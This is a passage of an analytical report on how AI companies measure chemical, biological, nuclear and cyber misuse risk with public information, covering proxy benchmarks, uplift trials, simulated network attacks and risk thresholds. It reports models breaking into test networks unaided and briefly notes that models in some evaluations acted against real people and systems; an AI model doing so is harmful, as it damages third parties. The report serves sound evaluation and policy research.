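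Hersman and Nelson are less convincing about lone actors. One of Anthropic's weapons scenarios covers small groups as well as individuals, and another covers moderately resourced attackers, including teams with expert support, who create a new weapon. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic later assessed whether that model could replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need.

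They have a better case on states. Anthropic did not intend the protections it described in February to withstand state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company. Some former officials consider states a pressing danger. Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, says in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing biological weapons. He wants their researchers kept away from the most capable models.

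The causal claim has much less evidence. Hersman and Nelson do not name any commitment or test that a company dropped because it lacked classified data. Anthropic gives other reasons for its priorities. An engineered virus could spread far beyond its first victims, whereas someone with chemical weapons would probably need many separate attacks to cause comparable harm, which would give the authorities chances to notice. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that cheaper synthetic DNA and standard laboratory kits have made biological materials easier to obtain, so knowledge matters more. These reasons would still apply if Anthropic had full access to intelligence, although companies may offer respectable reasons for doing what is convenient.

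Secrecy is a particularly poor explanation for the lack of chemical tests. Universities teach chemistry openly, and a company can hire chemists as easily as biologists. Secrecy is also a poor explanation for the lack of nuclear tests. Anthropic has worked with the US government on nuclear risks since 2024, partly on classified systems, and so had better access than most developers. It still left nuclear weapons out of its risk report, explaining that attackers are held back more by access to materials than by lack of knowledge. Perhaps Anthropic left the subject to government specialists, since the report also mentions close work with the Department of Energy on modelling nuclear risks, but even then missing data would not explain the omission.

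OpenAI's history further supports Hersman and Nelson. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* tracked chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats as one category. A later revision moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research topics because they did not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five criteria a risk must meet, one of which is that it can be measured. A serious danger can fail this criterion if a company needs classified information to measure it. OpenAI's remarks about classification suggest that secrecy contributed to the change, though the company might have made the same decision anyway because nuclear material is hard to obtain.

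The companies accept that they lack intelligence about attackers. Anthropic writes that governments know more about attackers' plans and intentions. Its risk report explains why the company cannot translate strong test results into an estimate of real-world risk, and the first reason listed is uncertainty about who the attackers are and how skilled they are. Anthropic names a consulting firm and a biosecurity organisation among the experts it consulted on its chemical and biological priorities, but no intelligence agency. This is good evidence that secrecy makes companies' risk estimates vaguer, but it is no evidence that secrecy decides which harms they study.

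In some fields, governments may have little to share. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a center where officials and companies could exchange classified threat information. It notes that cyberattacks are common and fairly predictable, while biological cases are rare. An agency with few cases to study may also have to guess at the routes to harm.

### What three physicists designed without secrets

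In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory asked two young physicists to design a nuclear weapon without using classified information. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country that might build a bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute at George Washington University, has published the surviving documents, but the Energy Department has removed nearly all the technical content from them.

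David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had only recently finished their doctorates, had to produce a "credible" design for a weapon that a small country could build in small numbers and that was powerful enough to matter militarily. They could use published literature, along with unclassified computing and technical support. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

The laboratory committee supervising the three physicists communicated with them only in writing, because a facial expression might have accidentally told them they were on the right track. The physicists still needed Q clearances, because the law would treat any weapon design they produced as Restricted Data as soon as it existed.

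The physicists needed about three person-years of work. They chose the harder of the two bomb types the United States had used in 1945, partly because they found it a more interesting problem. Two reviewers at the laboratory remarked that a real government might care less about scientific interest and more about quick results. The physicists finished their report in December 1966, and their design had a "hypothetical test" on paper in April 1967.

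The physicists are usually said to have succeeded. *No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, presents the experiment as proof that three physicists with no nuclear knowledge could design a working bomb. Dobson recalled that James Frank, a senior weapons designer at Livermore, told them afterwards that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

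Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment*, doubts this. The Energy Department blacked out the parts of the summary report that would settle the matter. The remaining text shows that the laboratory's detailed calculations disagreed with figures the physicists had given, and that its reviewers thought confidence in the expected force of the explosion was unwarranted. Wellerstein suspects that the weapon would have produced a few kilotons at most, if it had worked at all, well short of the dozen or so that the experiment's planners had in mind.

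Wellerstein also observed that nothing in the summary report showed that anyone except the physicists expected the design to work. Documents that the National Security Archive has since published weaken this point. In an introduction to later briefings for officials, Frank said that the experiment had been a success, and a State Department notice called the design workable. But the notice only announced a briefing, and it is unclear what Frank counted as success. The laboratory might have been satisfied with a design that exploded with a fraction of the intended force, even if that fell short of what the imaginary country wanted.

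Either way, the physicists got a long way with published sources, and a good deal of what a weapon designer needs was evidently not secret even then. The result is weaker evidence of what an ordinary person could do with the same sources. Frank placed the three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates and did not think that just any three could have done the same. They also had two decades of published research on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

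The Energy Department still withholds the list of publications that the physicists used. Every item on it was public, but the list itself would save a bomb designer a great deal of searching. A language model might do that searching for them. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model's answers are harmless just because they rest on public sources. Without the list, the developer's testers may not realise that the model has found the important sources.

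### Material and skill

The physicists did not build anything. Wellerstein points out that designing a bomb on paper is trivial compared with producing the nuclear material and assembling the device without being killed. The experiment's cost estimate supports this, since the major expense was plutonium. The plants to produce it would have cost around $60 million and needed several hundred staff, and running them would have cost about $10 million a year at 1960s prices.

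A terrorist group could not realistically pay for such an industry and hide it, so it would have to obtain existing material. Lackner and Kara think such a group might be able to build a crude device using public information, and that getting the material is therefore the main obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum agrees. If they are right, a developer can assess the danger from terrorists almost as well without access to weapon secrets, because better design advice doesn't help a group that lacks the material.

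The argument that material, not secrecy, is the obstacle is weaker for states, which can produce material themselves. Knowledge of production and design then matters a good deal, and the Atomic Energy Act restricts both. The argument does not apply to sabotage, since the dangerous material is already inside the plant. Even for theft, material is hard to get largely because sites guard it, partly by keeping their security arrangements secret. The argument therefore shows that weapon secrets matter less to terrorists, but not that security secrets do.

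The need for hands-on skill is a further obstacle. Frank told officials that most technical people thought knowledge and understanding were much harder to transfer than the basic facts that stolen blueprints might convey. Many others after the Second World War, Frank said, had believed in an atomic secret that a spy could pass on in a few pages. Scholars call such hard-to-transfer knowledge tacit. People gain it through practice and from colleagues, and find it difficult to write down. Wellerstein attributes American and Soviet designers' confidence in their weapons to long experience of nuclear tests, which no newcomer has.

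If tacit knowledge is important, opening the classified archives would help AI developers less than they might hope. An employee with a security clearance could read a weapon report and still be unable to tell whether a model's advice would work in practice. The company would need people who had done the work, and most of them are in government laboratories.

Specialists disagree about how much the need for skill protects against harm. Brent and McKelvey (2025) warn in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes overcome the barrier, but one success is little evidence of how many others tried and failed.

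In Anthropic's small laboratory trial in 2024, eight people attempted basic biology procedures, some with help from Claude and others with only the internet. Claude gave no measurable advantage, but both groups did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that hands-on skill may matter less than many people suppose. The trial was too small and its tasks too simple to settle the question, but researchers don't need a security clearance to repeat it with more volunteers and harder but harmless tasks.

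### Design, defences and attackers

The Nth Country Experiment concerned only weapon design. People who cite it to argue that secrecy is futile are talking about the kind of knowledge that is hardest to keep secret, because the physics is the same everywhere and scientists publish related work for peaceful purposes. Such knowledge can stay secret for decades, but a government cannot take it back once it is in libraries.

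Knowledge of defences is different because it concerns one place at one time. An operator can change a patrol or move an alarm, making a leaked plan partly out of date, and a physicist could not work out the new arrangement from general principles. Lackner and Kara warn that some of it may be inferred from satellite images and planning documents, but someone has to check those inferences against the actual site. A developer that wanted to test against real defences would need the operator's continuing help, since a single set of documents would soon become less useful.

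Public sources contain even less information about real attackers. Historians and journalists describe attacks that took place, but many of the most informative cases are probably plots that failed or that the police stopped early. Intelligence agencies have good reason to say little about these plots, since the details could expose an informant or a surveillance method. Without such cases, a developer may base its threat model on attackers who happened to become famous.

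Developers have some evidence of their own. According to the radio station WDBO, Anthropic's researchers found misuse by spyware vendors, politically motivated individuals and state-sponsored propaganda groups between December 2025 and August 2026. They also found unnamed users attempting research that could have led to biological weapons. But the company can count only the users it caught misusing its own models. It cannot see groups that used a competitor's model, or groups that didn't use one because they already had a nuclear engineer.

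## What can developers test with public information alone?

Most published evidence on whether AI models could help with severe misuse comes from proxy tests, which use no secret material. Testers ask a model questions that are harmless enough to publish, or more sensitive ones they keep private. They also compare how well people do harmless tasks with and without a model, and let models attack mock-ups of computer networks and industrial plants. Biology and cybersecurity have several useful proxy tests, but nuclear security has very few.

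### Questions harmless enough to publish

A good test of dangerous knowledge can also expose that knowledge to its readers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its designers tried to avoid this problem by asking about closely related knowledge instead. The set does not cover nuclear weapons.

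The team wrote a threat model for each field, then looked for topics that an attacker would learn before the dangerous ones, that are closely related to them, or that are part of them. An AI model that knows these topics probably knows some of the dangerous material too.

Specialists flagged any question they thought too sensitive, and the team removed it immediately. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more specialists checked every question in those fields. Lawyers then helped the team assess the set against US export controls. However, the academics and technical consultants who judged what was sensitive knew what their own fields regard as dangerous, which may differ from what a government has classified.

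Li and colleagues kept 122 of the rejected questions, all on biology, as a private set and tested two models on them. Each model scored about as well on the private questions as on the published ones. When the researchers altered the models to remove knowledge of hazardous biology, scores on both sets fell together. This suggests that the published questions are a fair stand-in for more dangerous ones. But the evidence covers only one field and two fairly small models, and both sets of questions came from the same project.

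A model with a low score on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to put its knowledge together in the right order. The test was therefore most useful while models did badly on it, and that period was short. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the biological tests of eight AI companies. They found that by June 2025 the best models were close to the maximum score on WMDP and most other published question sets in biology. They also thought many WMDP questions resembled a science quiz.

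Newer question sets come closer to laboratory work. In one part of LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, the model must find mistakes inserted into published laboratory procedures. Ho and Berg doubt that this measures danger, since an attacker could look up the correct procedure. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. Tests built on charts from scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images that everyday laboratory work produces.

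OpenAI designed those tasks to measure how well models help scientists. Anyone who uses them to judge danger must assume that a model that can explain why a harmless experiment failed could also explain why a dangerous one failed. That seems likely, but tests that use only harmless experiments cannot confirm it.

### Questions kept private

Testers can ask about more sensitive topics if they keep the questions private, which also makes future models less likely to learn the answers in training. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, took this approach with its Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in complex virology experiments. The questions were meant to be impossible to answer by searching the internet. Expert virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the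 experts, according to METR (2026).

The test needs no classified information, because it draws on what virologists learn through practice. Ho and Berg consider it much more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench because it covers this practical knowledge, though they are wary of inferring real danger from any quiz. The experts' low scores are another reason for caution. They got nearly four in five questions wrong but can evidently still do virology, so a model may outscore them without knowing what a beginner most needs to be told.

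Outsiders find it harder to assess the tests that companies design for themselves. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. For most of the rest, Ho and Berg could not tell what the company had measured. In one trial of Claude Opus 4, for example, Anthropic treated a fivefold improvement over people with only the internet as a sign of significant additional risk. Those people scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would be 125%, which could make sense if scores can exceed 100%. Anthropic did not publish the range. Ho and Berg accept that some details might help an attacker, but the range of possible scores would not.

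Results for one company's model on another company's private test were also rarely public. Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg found no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any.

Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that models could help amateurs make biological weapons, largely because the tests revealed so little. They still thought Anthropic was mostly right to tighten its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, since the danger was plausible and nobody could rule it out. Sceptics had objected that an attacker needs hands-on skill and access to a laboratory, and the tests did not fully address either point. Researchers can study both without secret information, though such studies cost much more than a quiz.

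### Trials with and without a model

To measure uplift, researchers must compare people who have a model with similar people who do not. In the early studies, participants planned on paper. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes two of them. OpenAI found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4 among 100 participants, and the research institute RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a model.

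*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest hands-on trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group had the internet, and the other also had the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

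For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to make does not cause disease. They received goals but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Only four of the 77 people with a model (5.2%) and five of the 76 without one (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. The measured uplift, *p*₁ − *p*₀, was −1.4 percentage points, well within the range of chance. People with a model did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference was not quite statistically significant, and they got further through most of the procedures. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. Both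 groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial could have missed real help from models. The researchers had planned for about 19% of people to succeed without a model and 40% with one. So few succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a model that doubled a person's odds.

Mistakes in choosing materials and methods also held people back, in addition to limited hands-on skill. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right pieces, of whom only 12 (21%) finished the task. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a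 combination and a method that could have worked, so up to 41% of those who had a chance of succeeding did.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue more generally in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a weak safeguard, because the simplest path to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives some support to this view, since more than half of the novices without a model learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher.

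Trials like this take too long to inform a decision about a particular model. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, after companies had released newer models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials separately from product releases, ideally every six months, and using them to check whether quicker tests predict anything. According to GovAI, the main obstacle is finding people who can organise the work, not the cost.

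*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports much larger effects on computer tasks, from a study of 57 novices and eight sets of biology problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Ten of the novices had no scientific background and answered written questions, while the other 47 could program and worked on longer problems. Novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, but they did worse than the models alone, so they were not getting all the help the models could give.

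The figure of 4.16 compares correct answers, while the laboratory trial's 1.4 compares completed laboratory tasks, so the two do not conflict. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word does not specify a study's design or the quantity it measures. A ratio can also mislead when the starting point is low. Going from 1% to 4% and from 20% to 80% are both fourfold increases, but they have very different consequences.

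The choice of comparison group matters too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that the AI company Reflection ran before releasing its Beam model. Novices used either Beam or Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to write plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Reflection wanted to know how much danger Beam would add when Kimi K3 was already available. That is a reasonable question before a release, but if every company compares its model with the latest rival, each release can look harmless while the total danger keeps growing. Reflection acknowledges that the results were not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

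Even a good trial doesn't directly measure the risk of real attacks. Ho and Berg point out that a laboratory trial can overstate the danger, because the organisers provide equipment that an attacker would struggle to obtain, or understate it, because a determined attacker has more time and motivation than a paid volunteer. In a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that a fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial would correspond to only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimate is a considered guess that no one has the data to check.

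### Imitation plants and networks

A government laboratory can build a realistic replica of a water plant for an AI model to attack, since nobody can let a model attack a working one. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory, runs a replica of a water treatment plant with real control equipment and simulated processes. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how PNNL researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to attack the replica in the summer of 2025.

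The researchers wanted to reproduce known kinds of attack so that defenders could find weaknesses, fix them and test again. They gave Claude ready-made tools and let it carry out the attacks in response to plain instructions. PNNL estimated that this took three hours instead of several weeks. When one tool failed to get past a Windows security feature, Claude switched to another known technique.

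The test is good evidence that a model can save experts time. It is weaker evidence about what a novice could do, since PNNL's specialists had built the tools and chosen the attacks. It was also a single demonstration, and the three-hour figure is PNNL's own estimate. Anthropic says that neither partner could have done the work alone, because PNNL had the expertise and the model plant while Anthropic had the AI model. Anthropic mainly lacked equipment and experience, and it could get both through a partnership without seeing any real plant's security plan.

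PNNL has no comparable model of a nuclear plant. PNNL's *Hydroelectric Dam Platform* lists five facilities in the series: a dam, a water treatment system, a seaport, a wastewater plant and a freight railway. The rules on Safeguards Information should not stop anyone from building a model of a fictional nuclear plant, but its designers would still need someone who knows real sites to judge whether the defences were realistic.

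The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government's AI testing body, builds simulated computer networks for models to attack. One, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. Another, Cooling Tower, includes the kind of control system that runs industrial machinery.

An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower because, the AI Security Institute noted, it got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the network. The failure was therefore weak evidence about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment, though people could easily have misread it as showing that the model couldn't. A newer version of the same model later completed both networks. It succeeded on Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

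In both of those networks, the designers had planted weaknesses that led from one stage to the next. UK AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate way in. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run without human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, the fastest of which took just over five hours and cost about $50 in computing.

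This is stronger evidence than a quiz score. The models found routes that the designers did not know about, and the testers needed no secret information to see whether a model had taken control of the network. But the result does not show that the models could break into any real company, because UK AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start.

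The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks but did not succeed against "fully hardened" targets. Testers may mean different things by "hardened", since UK AISI's network also had strong security controls. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 94% on Irregular's simulations but failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so the easier tests did not show how large the difference between the two models was.

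A test can also become too easy because its material is old. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws but only 39% on a version with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the new ones may be harder. Either way, a tester who saw only the first score would have overestimated the model's ability to exploit new flaws.

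Realistic tests can be dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models internet access during some cyber evaluations because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the models acted against real people and systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls before resuming most of its work around the start of October.

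### False reassurance and false alarm

A proxy test can give false reassurance if a model does badly on it but could still help a real attacker, or a false alarm if a model does well but would be of little use in practice.

Question sets are better at identifying harmless models than dangerous ones, at least while they remain hard. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, that every dangerous model passes a test, and that half of the harmless ones pass too. A model that fails is certainly harmless, while a pass raises the probability of danger from 10% to about 18%. If models improve until nine in ten of the harmless ones pass, a pass raises the probability only to about 11%, and very few models fail. These numbers are invented, but the published biology tests have also become easier for models to pass.

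Companies have responded by acting when they can no longer rule out a danger. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI likewise said when it first tested Astra that it could not rule out the "Critical" level of cyber capability, and it later confirmed that the model had reached that level. Companies that follow this policy accept some false alarms to avoid wrongly concluding that a model is safe, which is sensible when the possible harm is severe. But they may also restrict useful work in biology or security on weak evidence.

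Missing information can lead developers to underestimate or overestimate a model's risk, depending on what is missing. If they do not know about a route to harm, they will not test for it, and the model will look safer than it is. Li and colleagues similarly criticized private company tests for covering only a few specific routes. Intelligence about real attackers would help developers most in finding the routes they miss.

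Developers who do not know how a target defends itself are more likely to raise a false alarm. An imitation network without defenders is easier to attack than the same network with a security team watching it. Developers can also miss a real risk. A tester who has heard that nuclear plants are well protected may assume that a workable plan would fail.

False reassurance is the more worrying of the two because people are less likely to notice it. When a model refuses harmless questions, scientists complain and the company can re-examine its evidence, but no one complains about a test the company never thought to run. Secrets about attackers are therefore probably a greater obstacle to safety than secrets about defences.

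However, secrecy did not cause the clearest errors in the published tests. Hong and colleagues had too few successes to detect a moderate effect, and the models they used soon became outdated. Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the wrong part of Cooling Tower. Larger trials, newer models and better-designed networks would fix these problems without access to classified documents.

### What companies report for each danger

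Companies usually publish their results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes how they tested it. The tests depend much more on the danger being assessed than on the company.

Biology has the most varied evidence. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in a trial with 33 people at the level of a doctorate in biology. Plans by those who had the model scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, against 0.37 for those who had only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but none of the plans was good enough to work as written. This suggests that models can now help experts plan, and experts are more worrying than novices because they need less help. But these experts only planned laboratory work, while the novices in Active Site's trial carried it out. GovAI wants researchers to start developing trials for experts now, and expects these trials to be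 substantially harder to run.

For chemistry, companies have mostly relied on question sets and specialists' judgement. Nearly all the trials with human participants listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) concern biology. One exception is a 2024 Anthropic trial in which 30 experts worked on a mixture of CBRN topics and Claude 3 gave them no significant uplift. That result provides little evidence about current models and none specific to chemistry.

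| Danger | Main published tests | What they have found | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Question sets, planning exercises, laboratory trials | Large gains on computer tasks, small or uncertain gains in the laboratory | Laboratory trials with current models and with experts |
| Chemical | Question sets, specialists' judgement | Models know a great deal | Large trials with human participants |
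| Cyber | Exploiting software flaws, imitation networks | The newest models can break into a well-secured imitation network unaided | Active defenders and more industrial systems |
| Nuclear | Very few | No result comparable to the others | Public tests that specialists accept, and people who can mark them |

Part of the gap in the nuclear row exists because Anthropic and OpenAI have both prioritized biology. Government specialists have tested models on nuclear questions in classified settings, but the companies can publish little about the results in their system cards.

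A developer could still write a public set of nuclear questions, as Li and colleagues did for biology, by asking about physics and engineering closely related to the dangerous material. Checking whether scores on these questions predict knowledge of that material would be harder. Li and colleagues compared their published questions with 122 sensitive ones that they had written and could keep themselves. Equivalent questions about nuclear weapons would contain Restricted Data, so the developer would need people with government clearances to write them, store them and mark the answers.

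## How can a risk threshold be set when the baseline is secret?

Even if specialists trusted a test of a model on nuclear topics, the developer could not work out from the result alone how much danger the model adds. The added danger also depends on how many people attempt an attack and how often they would succeed without the model. That success rate is the baseline, and for attacks on guarded sites the best evidence about it is secret.

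### What a threshold should limit

For one kind of harm, the risk that a model adds each year is:

added risk = Σ *n* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *h*

The sum (Σ) covers each type of attacker, such as individuals, terrorist groups and states. For each type, *n* is the number of attempts a year, *p*₀ is the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model, *p*₁ is the chance that it succeeds with the model, and *h* is the harm from a successful attack. The figure for *p*₁ should take the model's safeguards into account, since a very capable model that reliably refuses to help attackers adds little risk.

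| Term | What the developer can find out | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year (*n*) | Suspicious requests to its own models | Intelligence on plots, including failed ones |
| Success without the model (*p*₀) | How well volunteers do on harmless tasks | Evidence on real attackers and on sites' defences |
| Success with the model (*p*₁) | How much the model improves those results, and how often its safeguards fail | The same evidence |
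| Harm (*h*) | Published studies of accidents and outbreaks | For a nuclear plant, details of the site |

The same test result can imply very different added risks, depending on the baseline. Suppose a test finds that a model raises attackers' success rate by half, and attackers make two attempts a year. If 0.1% of attempts succeed without the model, 0.15% succeed with it, and the model adds 2 × 0.0005 = 0.001 successes a year, or one every thousand years. If the baseline is 4%, the rate rises to 6% and the model adds 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 successes a year, or one every 25 years, which is forty times as many. A company willing to accept one extra success per century would release the model in the first case and hold it back in the second.

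Whether the baseline is low or high could depend entirely on facts the developer is not allowed to see. For example, an attack might succeed only if the attackers have a sound plan and then get past a site's defences. In a test, 20% of people produce a sound plan without the model and 30% with it. If the defences stop all but 0.5% of well-planned attacks, the baseline is 20% × 0.5% = 0.1%. If the defences let 20% of them through, it is 4%. The developer has measured planning correctly but still does not know which baseline applies.

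The developer must also decide how to apply its result to the real world. A rise from 20% to 30% is an increase of half, or of ten percentage points. With a real baseline of 0.1%, adding ten points would mean 0.2 extra successes a year, while an increase of half would mean 0.001. The increase of half is right in this example because the defences stop the same share of sound plans with or without the model's help. It would be too low if the model also helped attackers get past the guards or encouraged more people to try. In a passage about Claude Opus 4 that Ho and Berg quote, Anthropic wrote that it was not sure how uplift in an evaluation translates into real uplift, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model.

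Public history can narrow the range. A model that raises the chance of success by half adds half the current yearly number of successes, so the developer needs to know only the product of *n* and *p*₀. Governments may hide failed plots, but they could hardly hide a major release of radiation. With two attempts a year, a baseline of 4% would produce about five successes in sixty years. If there had been none, a baseline that high would be very hard to believe, because the chance of seeing no successes would be less than 1%.

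But a clean record would not prove that the model was safe to release. If the true rate were one successful attack in forty years, there would still be about a 22% chance of seeing none in sixty. At that rate, the model would add slightly more than one success per century. The past is also a poor guide if attackers have recently become more interested or defences have weakened. Intelligence agencies and operators would know about such changes first.

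### How companies word their thresholds

None of the five CBRN thresholds compared here quantifies the added risk. The wording for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta is as METR recorded it in December 2025.

| Developer and level | Whom the model helps | How much | Compared with | Nuclear weapons included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | "Novice" actors with basic relevant training | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 | No |
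| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | "Significantly help" them obtain and use weapons | Not stated | No |
| Google DeepMind, "uplift level 1" | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI | Yes |
| Microsoft, "High" | People with a technical education, or experts if the threat is new | "Meaningful uplift" | Not stated | Yes |
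| Meta, first outcome | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Enough to succeed at complex laboratory work | What people could do without frontier AI | No |

The most important words, such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe", aren't defined precisely enough to ensure that two assessors would agree. In the invented example, a rise from 4% to 6% can be described as a 50% increase, an increase of two percentage points, or one more successful attack every 25 years. Someone could reasonably call a 50% increase significant and an increase of two percentage points trivial. Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds allow flexibility while methods of assessing risk are still immature.

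Google DeepMind's threshold is the closest to the formula, because expected harm combines all of the formula's terms. That also makes it the hardest to apply without secret evidence. The OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds mostly concern what the model can help someone do. A company can test this more easily, but it is a less direct measure of the danger.

Companies can be more precise when they choose to. In May, Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to better match its threat model. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few specialists who can develop such weapons. In footnotes to the current policy, Anthropic gives millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes as examples of the team's resources. It puts the number of specialists in the hundreds and the harm at the level of COVID-19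 or worse. Anthropic did not need classified information to specify any of this, but the threshold still has no figure for how likely the team must be to succeed.

Three of the companies also use a fixed point of comparison. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, uses a world with only the best models of 2023. This prevents the baseline from rising as every company's models improve. It specifies which tools people had, but not how often they would have succeeded with them.

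OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) warns that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. It scores twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from established practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The scores involve judgement and cover only what companies have written down, and some of the policies have changed since.

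Stelling and colleagues want companies to state the greatest risk they will accept, as a probability and a severity. Otherwise a company decides what is acceptable through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders cannot easily tell when it has relaxed its standards. Secrecy does not excuse a company from stating a limit, because it can announce that it would accept, for example, one extra successful attack per century without knowing any secrets. Checking whether its model stays within that limit would require secret information, but if the limit is clear, a government with the right evidence could check it.

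### Why OpenAI has no nuclear threshold

OpenAI used to rate its models' nuclear risk on a scale from "low" to "critical". When it tested its o1 model, OpenAI had nine radiological and nuclear specialists question a version that had not been trained to refuse. A senior member of the company's national security team found the specialists, and OpenAI screened them for experience in government and industry.

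In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risk to its research categories, citing secrecy and physical barriers. It does not say which of its five criteria for tracking a risk this one failed. It describes its research categories as areas that need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously, or that do not directly cause harm. The second description hardly fits nuclear weapons, so OpenAI probably moved the risk because it could not yet be measured rigorously.

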